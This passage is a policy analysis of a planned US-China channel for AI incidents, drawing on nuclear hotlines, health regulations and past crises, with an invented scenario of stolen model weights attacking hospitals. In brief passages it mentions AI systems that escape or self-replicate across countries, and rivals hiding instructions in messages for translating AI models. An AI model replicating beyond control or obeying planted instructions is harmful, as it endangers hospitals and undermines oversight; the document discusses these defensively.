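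A partial warning is a compromise that can reveal more than the sender intends. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the secret discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that would work on ordinary computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other guesses. Nobody has officially confirmed them, but Chinese cryptographers could draw inferences from the same list.

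A warning with too little detail may fail to convince. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community views the NSA as a malicious actor. If Washington privately recommended new encryption to a Chinese official without explaining why, the official would reasonably ask whether the Americans already knew how to break it. The sender could help a little by including a hash of the full technical finding. The hash would reveal nothing at the time, but once the details were public it would prove that the warning had been honest, which would make the next one easier to believe.

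The NSA also has mixed motives as an intermediary, because it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. A flaw that endangers American banks may help it read Chinese messages. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking finding by an AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that the government should decide "who sees what when". Such rules could keep dangerous findings from leaking, but they would also let an agency that benefits from secrecy decide whether other countries are warned.

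For vulnerabilities like these, a public recommendation is probably better than a private message to a rival. It gives defenders everywhere the same advice at once, and in December it reached Chinese readers within a day. The dilemma is much milder when an AI system has malfunctioned or escaped. A country can share the system's internet addresses, explain how to block it and say that nobody sent it on purpose. Doing so is embarrassing but teaches the recipient little about how to attack, so the United States and China have the least excuse to stay silent about these events.

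## How emergency channels in other fields have performed

Governments have warned one another about military emergencies, nuclear accidents and epidemics for decades, mostly through three kinds of arrangement. A leaders' line connects presidents or defense ministers directly. A duty office has staff available day and night to exchange messages in an agreed format. Under a legal duty to notify, a government must report certain events to an international body, sometimes by a deadline.

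### Lines between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived many hours late. To cable Moscow, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger, who took them to the Western Union office. The ambassador later recalled that his staff "could only pray" that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

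The United States proposed a direct link with Moscow in December 1962, and it opened on August 30, 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that an earlier proposal for such a link, in 1958, had failed, so the Cuban Missile Crisis probably mattered more than the technology. The "red telephone" was a teletype machine, and typed messages gave each side time to read carefully before replying. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington wanted to reserve the link for emergencies moving too fast for normal consultation.

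The best-documented use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. Johnson's early messages were reassuring, but Kosygin complained that Israel was still attacking Syria. On June 10 he threatened military action and warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by moving American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the territory it wanted.

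Miller concludes that a hotline only carries messages, which can calm a crisis or inflame it. In 1971 the Nixon White House used the hotline to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. President Jimmy Carter claimed to have used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The hotline's speed also caused a problem in 1967, when messages between the US and Soviet leaders moved so much faster than ordinary diplomacy that neither leader took account of an important meeting between their own diplomats.

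### Duty offices

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American center opened in the State Department on April 1, 1988. Unlike the leaders' hotline, it mostly handles routine messages, such as notices of missile movements and upcoming test launches.

The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the center handles treaty notices. The agency responsible for the subject drafts the notice. Watch officers check its format and treaty compliance, other staff review it, and the center sends it within a set period. American notices go out in English, and the receiving country translates them. Watch officers translate incoming foreign notices and distribute them to the agencies that need them. Because the treaty requires these notices, officials don't have to decide each time whether to communicate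 with Moscow.

By 2012 the center was exchanging information with more than 55 governments, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). It has two backup sites, and its lines to Russia run through both satellites and undersea cables. On September 11, 2001, the plane that hit the Pentagon cut normal military communications with Russia just as American forces were going on higher alert, which Moscow could have taken for preparation to attack. The center's line still worked, and the United States used it to explain that the alert was "not directed at Russia", TIME reported in 2023.

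The line has stayed open despite losing much of its routine traffic. Until March 2023, Russia sent more than 1,000 messages a year, nearly all of them under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. After Russia suspended the treaty, American officials expected the total to fall below 10 percent of its 2019 level. But Russia kept its center staffed and still sent occasional notices of ballistic missile launches.

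An even busier military line connected the American and Russian air operations centers while both countries' pilots were flying over Syria. In 2017 the two sides used it as often as 10 or 12 times a day.

The United Nations has tried to create something similar for cyber incidents, with a directory of points of contact in each country. It opened in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states and had more than 120 by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). A few weeks after the launch, UN staff ran a "ping test", emailing every contact to ask for confirmation within 24 hours. A simulated incident followed in March 2025.

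A ping test can show that an email address works, but not that whoever reads the email is allowed to say anything useful. Argentina made much the same point at a UN meeting in July 2026. Vanuatu, where the same few officials must answer several international networks, said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

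Governments have also failed to agree on a standard message. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2024) records that Indonesia suggested five fields: the subject, a short description of the incident, what the sender has done, what it wants from the recipient and whom to call. That seems sensible and fairly harmless, but Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026) reports that even a voluntary template remained unsettled after four years of talks. At the 2024 session, South Africa asked how the directory would help in an actual incident, and Canada pointed to examples from regional directories.

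### Legal duties to notify

Early on April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and Moscow announced the accident only that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify any country that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must do this "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and the state must then supply details that help others protect themselves, such as the weather and the likely path of the radiation.

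The duty applies only if the radiation could matter for safety in another country, so a state can stay silent about some accidents without breaking the convention. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in Russia, probably to a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right.

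The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, are more exact. Governments revised them in 2005, after China had concealed the spread of SARS. National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They ask four questions:

- Could the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
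- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A government can therefore follow the rules and still leave the WHO uninformed for three days after the news reaches the capital. The threshold for notification is low, but the WHO can tolerate false alarms because its staff check reports before they advise anyone to act.

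The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial information and ask a government to confirm it. The government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. This was important in the first weeks of COVID-19.

On December 30, 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals internal notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The notices leaked, and the next day the city published a bulletin reporting 27 cases. WHO staff learned of the outbreak from the bulletin and an online disease-monitoring service, not from a formal notification. The WHO asked China for confirmation on January 1. China replied on January 3, well after the 24-hour deadline, and reported 44 cases.

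Scientific information also spread slowly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but other countries got the genome only on January 11, when a team in Shanghai published it without official approval. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on January 20 that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO's advisers were divided when they met two days later, and the organization did not declare an international emergency until January 30. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by January 22.

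The duty to notify worked badly, but the WHO's right to ask questions worked moderately well. The WHO used that right to force a reply from China within days, though it could not make China reveal everything its scientists knew.

A government that reports quickly may also suffer for it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the world about a new COVID-19 variant, later called omicron, and within days many countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. A health minister elsewhere could easily conclude that South Africa would have done better to wait.

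### American calls to China

Regular contact between Washington and Beijing reduced the danger of misjudgment during a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, according to USIP (2019). In 1998 the governments set up a line between their presidents. But in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days.

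On Sunday, April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, told The Wire China that the Foreign Ministry wasn't accepting his embassy's calls. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that he needed almost half a day to find anyone to talk to. President George W. Bush said he tried about 12 times to call Chinese President Jiang Zemin.

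Some of the delay had ordinary causes. Chinese government offices were mostly closed on Sundays, and an oral history published by ADST (2016), an association of American diplomats, describes poor coordination between Beijing and Hainan. Officials in Beijing may not have known enough to answer. But Sunday closures do not explain why Bush could not get through for days. China released the crew after 11 days, after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

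The 2008 agreement on the US-China defense line allows a 48-hour wait but does not prevent officials from talking at once. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. A Pentagon adviser recalled that when the Americans called, "It just rang." The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but nothing happened.

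On February 4, 2023, the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The United States said it was spying, while China said it was studying the weather. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The Americans reached the right office quickly, unlike in 2001, but better equipment would not have helped because the Chinese government did not want to talk.

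The same line had worked in the autumn of 2020, when China feared that President Trump was about to attack its outposts in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) partly credits track II participants, who had told American defense officials how worried the Chinese were. In 2020 the Americans were offering information that China badly wanted, while in 2023 they were offering to explain something it considered an outrage.

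The two militaries also hold regular talks on maritime safety under a 1998 agreement, though these are not an emergency line. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, more than two years after the previous meeting, and have continued since. The latest round was in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026. The two sides reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and set an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

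### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Many Chinese strategists think that a crisis line encourages Washington to take bigger risks, because it can count on a quick call to limit the damage. In their view, American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating close to China, and rules for safe encounters might imply that these patrols are legitimate. Beijing therefore wants to discuss what it regards as the root cause, including American support for Taiwan, before it discusses how to manage accidents.

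Freeman and McFarland give two more reasons for silence. Some Chinese experts see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a reassuring call would waste that chance. The weaker military may also benefit from secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces and similar fears of a surprise attack, while Chinese scholars argue that the same openness would be too risky for their country.

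American officials reply that both countries need "guardrails", because an accident can escalate regardless of who had the right to be there. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure, and called the result "really dangerous". The United States also insists on its right to operate wherever international law allows, which suggests that the patrols would continue even without a hotline.

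The Chinese objection that hotlines encourage risk-taking has some force, since people do take more risks when they expect less harm. Seat belts, for example, may make some drivers bolder. But removing a safety measure makes sense only if the extra risk-taking does more damage than the measure prevents, and nobody has shown this for hotlines. The objection is also weaker because China has agreed to hotlines with South Korea, Vietnam and Japan, among others, so it does not reject them in general. It objects mainly to the American patrols.

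Some Americans are just as skeptical for a different reason. A 2022 article from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argued that another hotline would give "false hope" of resolving disputes faster. That seems right if officials plan for a crisis assuming that China will answer. But a line that works only occasionally is still worth having, because it costs little and the calls that get through may be the most important ones.

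### What the busier channels had in common

| Channel | Routine traffic | Who can answer | Scope | What political disputes did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow leaders' line | Regular tests | The leader | Any grave crisis | It has stayed open since 1963 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Over 1,000 Russian messages a year until 2023 | Duty staff, for set messages | Mostly arms control notices | Most Russian messages stopped, but the line stayed open |
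| US-Russia line over Syria | Up to 12 uses a day | Air operations centers | Aircraft over one country | Russia announced suspensions in 2017, but the line was busy that August |
| US-China defense line | Tests and greetings | Senior leaders | Any military crisis | China has ignored or refused calls |
| US-China maritime talks | Scheduled meetings | Delegations of officers | Safety at sea and in the air | China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 |

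Regular use of an emergency channel lets staff find broken equipment and confusing wording before a crisis. It also makes messages less politically sensitive. A defense minister who takes an urgent call from Washington may seem to be giving in, but a missile notice doesn't look like a concession when many have been sent before it.

The recipient's authority to answer probably matters most. In Freeman and McFarland's account, a junior Chinese official who talks to a foreign government risks accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. A duty office avoids part of this problem because its staff can pass on an agreed kind of message without speaking for their government. The Washington-Moscow line avoids it by reaching someone who needs no permission to answer.

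In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks fit that description, yet China suspended them over an unrelated dispute. A narrow scope makes a channel easier to restore but does not fully protect it from suspension. Suspending a meeting is also an easy way to protest, and governments may prefer it to something more dangerous.

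None of these features guarantees that a channel will work. The leaders' line had a broad scope and little routine traffic, yet Washington and Moscow used it because each feared that the other might start a nuclear war. It is also hard to tell how much routine traffic creates cooperation and how much it reflects cooperation that already exists. New START produced all those messages, but the treaty existed because both governments wanted it.

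### Where the precedents fail for AI

A government owns its missiles and knows when it is about to launch one, but in an AI incident a private company usually has the logs, the model and the people who understand them. A government's duty officer may therefore have nothing to send. Epidemics are a closer parallel because doctors see the patients first, and in Wuhan the information moved slowly even though the state ran the hospitals. A foreign company may also know more about an AI incident than either government does. Yet Dominioni notes that when UN members discussed cyber incidents, China and the United States were both cautious about giving companies a formal role, such as their own points of contact.

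Outsiders can often check a warning about a physical event. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union disclosed it. An AI attack also leaves traces abroad, but they may not show which model was responsible or whether anyone directed it to attack. Other countries will therefore have less independent evidence to judge an explanation, and a government that stays silent is less likely to be caught.

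The older deadlines are also far too long. In the replication experiment described earlier, an AI model spread from Canada to three other countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The health regulations allow 72 hours for assessing and reporting an outbreak, enough time for the model to repeat that spread 26 times. Even the 24-hour ping test would be a poor guide to whether an office could help while such an attack was spreading. Engineers and automatic defenses would have to handle most of the response in the first minutes, but a message between governments could still arrive in time to affect later decisions, including whether to retaliate.

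## What an AI incident channel needs in order to work

Washington and Beijing have each published one sentence about their AI incident channel. In the American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the September visit has a nearly identical sentence, with "AI" instead of "SI".

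Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. The Chinese summary covers the armed forces separately, reporting that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This separation suggests that Beijing sees the AI channel as civilian.

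In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents.

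A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It also reported that Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of serious incidents involving "its SI models". Read narrowly, that wording does not cover a victim asking whose model is attacking it. EconoTimes was summarizing a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

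### No sign of an open line

On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (Zhu, 2026), an assessment published on December 3, discusses technology competition at length but does not mention the channel. As of December 6, there was no public sign that it had opened. The governments may have set it up quietly, but until one of them confirms this, other countries should assume it does not work.

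Politics could disrupt the channel before an AI emergency occurs. The first AI dialogue was part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a trade dispute could interrupt work on AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, BigGo Finance reported. Zhu expects further controls and thinks Trump may approve new arms sales to Taiwan. China has previously suspended military talks because of disputes over Taiwan.

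Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful after the September summit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), he said the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That effort needs officials with specific jobs, and neither government has announced any.

### Rival designs

Several groups have published designs for an AI incident channel. Karson and Koh propose a light, voluntary channel through which civilian agencies would share technical facts about urgent incidents. Both governments would formally recognize it and provide for its renewal, but neither would have to send anything.

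Godek and Elmgren propose a larger standing dialogue. Its members would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases. The reviews are a valuable addition because officials who never discuss a failed exchange will probably repeat its mistakes.

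The Institute for Security and Technology article *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Karson and Koh agree and would keep the channel in regular use between emergencies.

Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written Brookings interview from before the May summit, adds detail to Kyle Chan's January proposals for safety guidelines, hotlines and information sharing. The guidelines would be nonbinding, and the two countries would share examples of prompts, patterns of behavior and the kinds of attacker involved. Chan wants both formal and informal emergency contacts. The informal ones could help when officials are waiting for political permission to use the formal line.

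Ruhl's 2024 article in Lawfare makes the most ambitious proposal, a hotline and a formal agreement modeled on a 1971 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents. The AI version could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Ruhl pointed out that American companies already had to tell their government about such runs. But that rule came from an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, so the US government might not know about the runs it would have to report.

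| Proposal | Military incidents | Companies | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Excluded if clearly hostile; civilian agencies run the channel | Reached through CAISI | Voluntary |
| Godek and Elmgren | Covered by military subgroups and existing defense lines | Represented in subgroups | Agreed procedures |
| Hass and Chan | Possibly a separate dialogue | Use shared information to improve their defenses | Nonbinding guidelines |
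| Ruhl | Covered by the same hotline, or by existing ones | No stated role | Formal agreement |

The disagreement about military incidents is partly about whether a military or a civilian office would answer the call. Ruhl imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does is unintended, and a civilian office could do little more than pass that message on. But Karson and Koh worry that political disputes disrupt military channels especially easily.

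In the first hour of an AI incident, it may be unclear whether a military is involved. The civilian office should therefore accept every report about software and send the defense line a copy of any that might involve weapons or armed forces, using the same reference number. The planned military memorandum could require this.

Company representatives would help the governments write definitions, because they know how the systems fail. During an incident, they should advise their own government's duty officer and not send messages themselves. A company has reasons to play down an accident, and a foreign government might mistake its statement for an official one.

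The best compromise on binding duties is probably for both governments to promise to answer warnings but leave sending them voluntary. A duty to send warnings is hard to enforce because a government can claim that it did not know about an incident, but a duty to answer is easy to check because the sender knows when its message arrived. Unanswered calls have also been the main failure on American lines to China.

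Chan also wants the channel to help "clarify attribution", meaning who carried out an attack, but Karson and Koh would exclude that subject. A government can safely deny responsibility without discussing who was responsible, so the channel should allow denials and leave attribution to diplomats and intelligence agencies.

### The people at each end

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American point of contact, with technical support from CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models. The department already operates the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and they would copy its mixed leadership by appointing a director from the department and a deputy from CAISI. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart, but the Cyberspace Administration could lead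 instead because it has more technical knowledge and is closer to senior leaders.

Whichever agencies the governments choose, each shift needs an engineer who can understand the incident and a diplomat who can get a decision. Otherwise, the office may forward a message that nobody there understands, or understand it but have no authority to reply. Each seat must be filled 168 hours a week, which is a little over four full-time jobs. Allowing for holidays and illness, the two seats need about ten people, a small cost for either government.

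Each major developer also needs a duty engineer whom the office can reach at any hour. The company's lawyers should agree before an attack which facts the engineer may share. The engineer should be able to check quickly whether a file someone has found contains the company's weights. Otherwise, the government could spend a day answering "we don't know" when somebody in California or Hangzhou could have given it the answer in ten minutes.

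For open-weight models, the engineer can identify the model but usually not the person running it. The office has to explain this, or the recipient may blame the developer's country for an attack that anyone could have launched.

### Making sure that messages are real and arrive

AI can imitate voices, so a caller who sounds like the American duty officer may be someone else. Each written message should carry a digital signature, a code that only someone with the sender's secret key can produce. The recipient checks it with a matching public key, which the two offices should exchange in person. For telephone calls, the officers could use a sealed list of code words and cross each one off after use. These measures prevent a third party from forging a warning or a confession.

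Message signatures should use post-quantum methods because of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5. Otherwise, an attacker who learned to exploit those weaknesses might be able to sign messages as either government.

A genuine message can also do harm if the receiving office uses an AI model to translate or summarize it, because a rival could hide instructions for that model in the text. A person should therefore read the original, and the computers that receive messages should not run AI agents. Staff should never install software sent over the channel, even if the sender calls it a repair.

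The channel needs a backup because an attack may disable the networks it uses. Messages could travel by satellite, by cable or through the embassies. An embassy could receive the message over its own equipment, print it and send a diplomat to deliver it to the host government, which is slow but hard to hack. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

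Suppose that a warning passes through six links between a laboratory's engineer and a foreign official who can act on it, and that each link works 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

of the time. If every link has a substitute that works in nine out of ten cases when the original fails, each link becomes 99.5 percent reliable and the chain about 97 percent. But two routes that depend on the same cloud company are likely to fail together, so a backup is worth much less if it shares equipment with the original.

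### Words, fields and deadlines

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so if an American reports a model's "safety failure", a Chinese reader may think that someone broke into it. A translator can render "incident" as *shìjiàn*, an event that may be deliberate, or *shìgù*, an accident. The offices should number each important term and agree on its meaning in both languages. If number 14 means "unknown people have copied a model's weights", the officer in Beijing does not have to interpret an English sentence. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary could supply some of the definitions.

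Karson and Koh list three sources for a standard message: the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, and a harm-classification framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These mostly serve people who study incidents afterwards. A duty officer needs a shorter form, with a separate field for what the sender does not know, so that officials who pass the message on do not present a guess as a fact.

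The three alert levels proposed earlier, notice, warning and emergency, could each have deadlines:

| Level | Confirm receipt | Give a first answer | Send updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 4 hours | Within 2 working days | When there is news |
| Warning | Within 30 minutes | Within 4 hours | Daily |
| Emergency | Within 10 minutes | Within 1 hour | Hourly, even if there is no news |

The channel needs incident levels so that an unconfirmed report doesn't cause the same alarm as an attack, and reply deadlines so that silence doesn't look like guilt. Separating confirmation of receipt from the answer matters more than the exact times. Any duty officer can confirm that a message arrived. For the first answer, leaders could approve a few replies in advance, such as "we see the same thing", "we do not see it" and "we are checking whether this is ours". A Chinese officer could then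 reply within the hour without waiting for the leadership to agree on a position.

### Confidentiality and practice

A company or an official may stay silent if a warning could become evidence for a lawsuit or new sanctions. The governments should therefore promise to keep messages private for a set period, such as 90 days, and not to use a warning to punish whoever sent it. The US executive branch could keep only part of this promise, because Congress and the courts can demand documents. The promise of privacy should not cover technical details that others need to defend themselves, such as the address of a server that is attacking hospitals.

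The offices should test the line every week, at times the recipient does not know in advance. A test should count as a success only if someone who is allowed to act replies. If 29 tests in a row succeed, the offices can be about 95 percent confident that the line works at least nine times in ten, because a line that worked exactly that often would pass all 29 less than 5 percent of the time. Running 29 weekly tests would take about seven months.

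Longer exercises should include the laboratories. In one, the sender could discover after an hour that its first message was wrong, so that staff practice admitting mistakes. In another, the usual officials could be on holiday, so that the channel does not come to depend on the people who designed it.

### A stolen model attacks hospitals

In this invented case, criminals have stolen the weights of an American company's model. They use it to lock patient records and demand money, but the first clues point to an American government operation. The attack begins at 8 a.m. in Washington, which is 9 p.m. in Beijing.

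| Hours since the start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A hospital in Chengdu loses its patient records. Hospitals in Lyon, São Paulo and Cleveland lose theirs within 40 minutes. |
| 1:00 | The Chengdu hospital tells the Chinese authorities. Investigators trace the attack to rented servers in Virginia, and the methods remind them of earlier American spying. |
| 2:00 | The cloud company that owns the servers finds a huge file on one of them and suspects that it is an AI model. It calls the leading American developers. |
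| 2:45 | One developer matches the file to its own weights, discovers the theft and calls CAISI. |
| 3:30 | The American office sends an emergency message. |
| 3:38 | The Chinese office confirms receipt. |
| 4:20 | The Chinese office replies that it sees the same attack, lists six more server addresses and asks for the Virginia servers to be shut down. |
| 5:00 | The cloud company disconnects the servers. Chinese engineers see the traffic from them stop. |
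| 7:00 | Copies of the model in other countries resume the attack. Both offices send the new addresses to the countries concerned. |
| 24:00 | Each government publicly says that it believes criminals are responsible. |

The American office's first message might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and type | US-12. Real event, not a drill. |
| Level | Emergency |
| Time sent | 11:30 a.m. in Washington, 12:30 a.m. in Beijing |
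| What is happening | An AI model is locking patient records at hospitals in China, France, Brazil and the United States. |
| What we know | An American company made the model. Unknown people copied its weights. At least one copy is running on rented servers in Virginia. |
| What we do not know | Who is running it, and whether there are other copies. |
| Government involvement | None known to this office. We are asking other agencies and will reply by 1:30 p.m. Washington time. |
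| What we are doing | The cloud company plans to disconnect the Virginia servers by 1 p.m. |
| What you can do | Block the 14 addresses below. Disconnect hospital backups from the network. |
| What we ask | Send us any other addresses you see. Please talk to us before taking any action against the United States. |
| Confidence | High about which model it is. Low about who is responsible. |
| Next message | 12:30 p.m. Washington time, even if we have no news |

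The field on government involvement is the hardest to fill in because the duty officer does not know what every intelligence agency is doing. A flat denial would be more reassuring, but if an agency later turned out to be involved, Beijing would have good reason to ignore message US-13.

A long delay is most likely at the developer, where managers may want to understand their legal position before admitting that someone stole the company's most valuable product. If they waited a day, Chinese officials would spend that day with evidence pointing to the United States. A spokesperson might publicly accuse Washington, and any Chinese official who then believed the American explanation would have to contradict their own government.

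**Disbelief.** Suppose that Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that Washington ordered the attack. They expect an innocent government to deny it 95 percent of the time and a guilty one 85 percent of the time. After a denial, the chance of guilt is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 47%.

So the denial hardly changes the chance of guilt. But a guilty government would lose part of its operation by disconnecting the servers. If an innocent government would manage to disconnect them 60 percent of the time and a guilty one would do it only 10 percent of the time, then seeing the traffic stop reduces the chance of guilt from 50 to about 14 percent. A guilty government might sacrifice a few servers to win trust, though, and if it would do so 30 percent of the time, the chance of guilt falls only to 33 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a warning should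 contain something useful that the recipient can check.

An incident channel needs safeguards against both mistaken and forged messages. If the Americans had wrongly said that every copy was in Virginia, the Chengdu hospital might have reconnected its computers at hour five and been attacked again at hour seven. The offices need a rule that a correction must quote the mistaken sentence and replace it, because a vague update may leave the old version in use. The criminals could also send a forged message urging hospitals to install a "repair" that does more damage. The signature should expose the forgery. If it doesn't, the rule against installing software would still protect the hospitals.

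### Objections to the channel

A government could attack a rival and then use the channel to call it an accident. If the recipient keeps its defenses up while it asks questions, the lie delays retaliation by only a few hours, and if the lie is discovered, the attacker cannot use the channel again. Losing the channel is a weaker deterrent if the attack is the start of a war, because the attacker may no longer care about its reputation. Military commanders should therefore treat a reassuring message as one piece of evidence and keep watching for other signs.

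A state could also use the channel to spy. The American office might send a list of addresses and watch which ones China blocks, to learn what Chinese networks can detect. The form above doesn't ask the recipient to describe its damage or defenses, which makes such spying harder but not impossible. Each year the offices could review how many alerts turned out to be real, which would expose a side that kept sending false ones.

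The sender also takes a risk, because the addresses in the hospital message lead to machines that may hold a stolen frontier model, which Chinese intelligence would want to copy. In the example, Chinese investigators had already found the Virginia servers, so the message revealed little. If they had not, Washington would want to disconnect the servers before sending the addresses, leaving Chinese hospitals under attack for longer. The offices could reduce this conflict between protecting the model and helping the hospitals by first sending general advice, such as to disconnect backups.

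Skeptics can also say that the channel lets two governments look responsible while they continue to race. Some evidence supports this. More than two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly named an office to answer messages. In the Brookings interview, Chan thought Xi might use a summit to show the world that the two countries were working together on AI.

The governments could answer skeptics by publishing how many times they test the channel each year and how long replies usually take, without revealing any messages. If they refused, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the channel was more than an announcement. A working channel would not replace safety rules, but it would be useful even if both governments had set it up mainly for appearances.

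Beijing might also demand concessions for taking part, which is a common American complaint about dialogues with China. Karson and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, so that neither sees the channel as a favor to the other.

### Warning everyone else

In the hospital case, France and Brazil need the same information as China and the United States, but neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly explained how they would get it. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global AI governance. He replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He was speaking about governance in general, and a warning has to move much faster.

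| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relays through allies | Secure lines and existing trust | Countries without a powerful ally may hear last |
| AI safety institutes | Staff who understand the models | Few countries have one, and most are not emergency services |
| Cyber response teams | Daily experience of blocking attacks, in most countries | They cannot speak for their governments about who is responsible |
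| A UN body | Open to nearly every government | Slow to create and exposed to political disputes |

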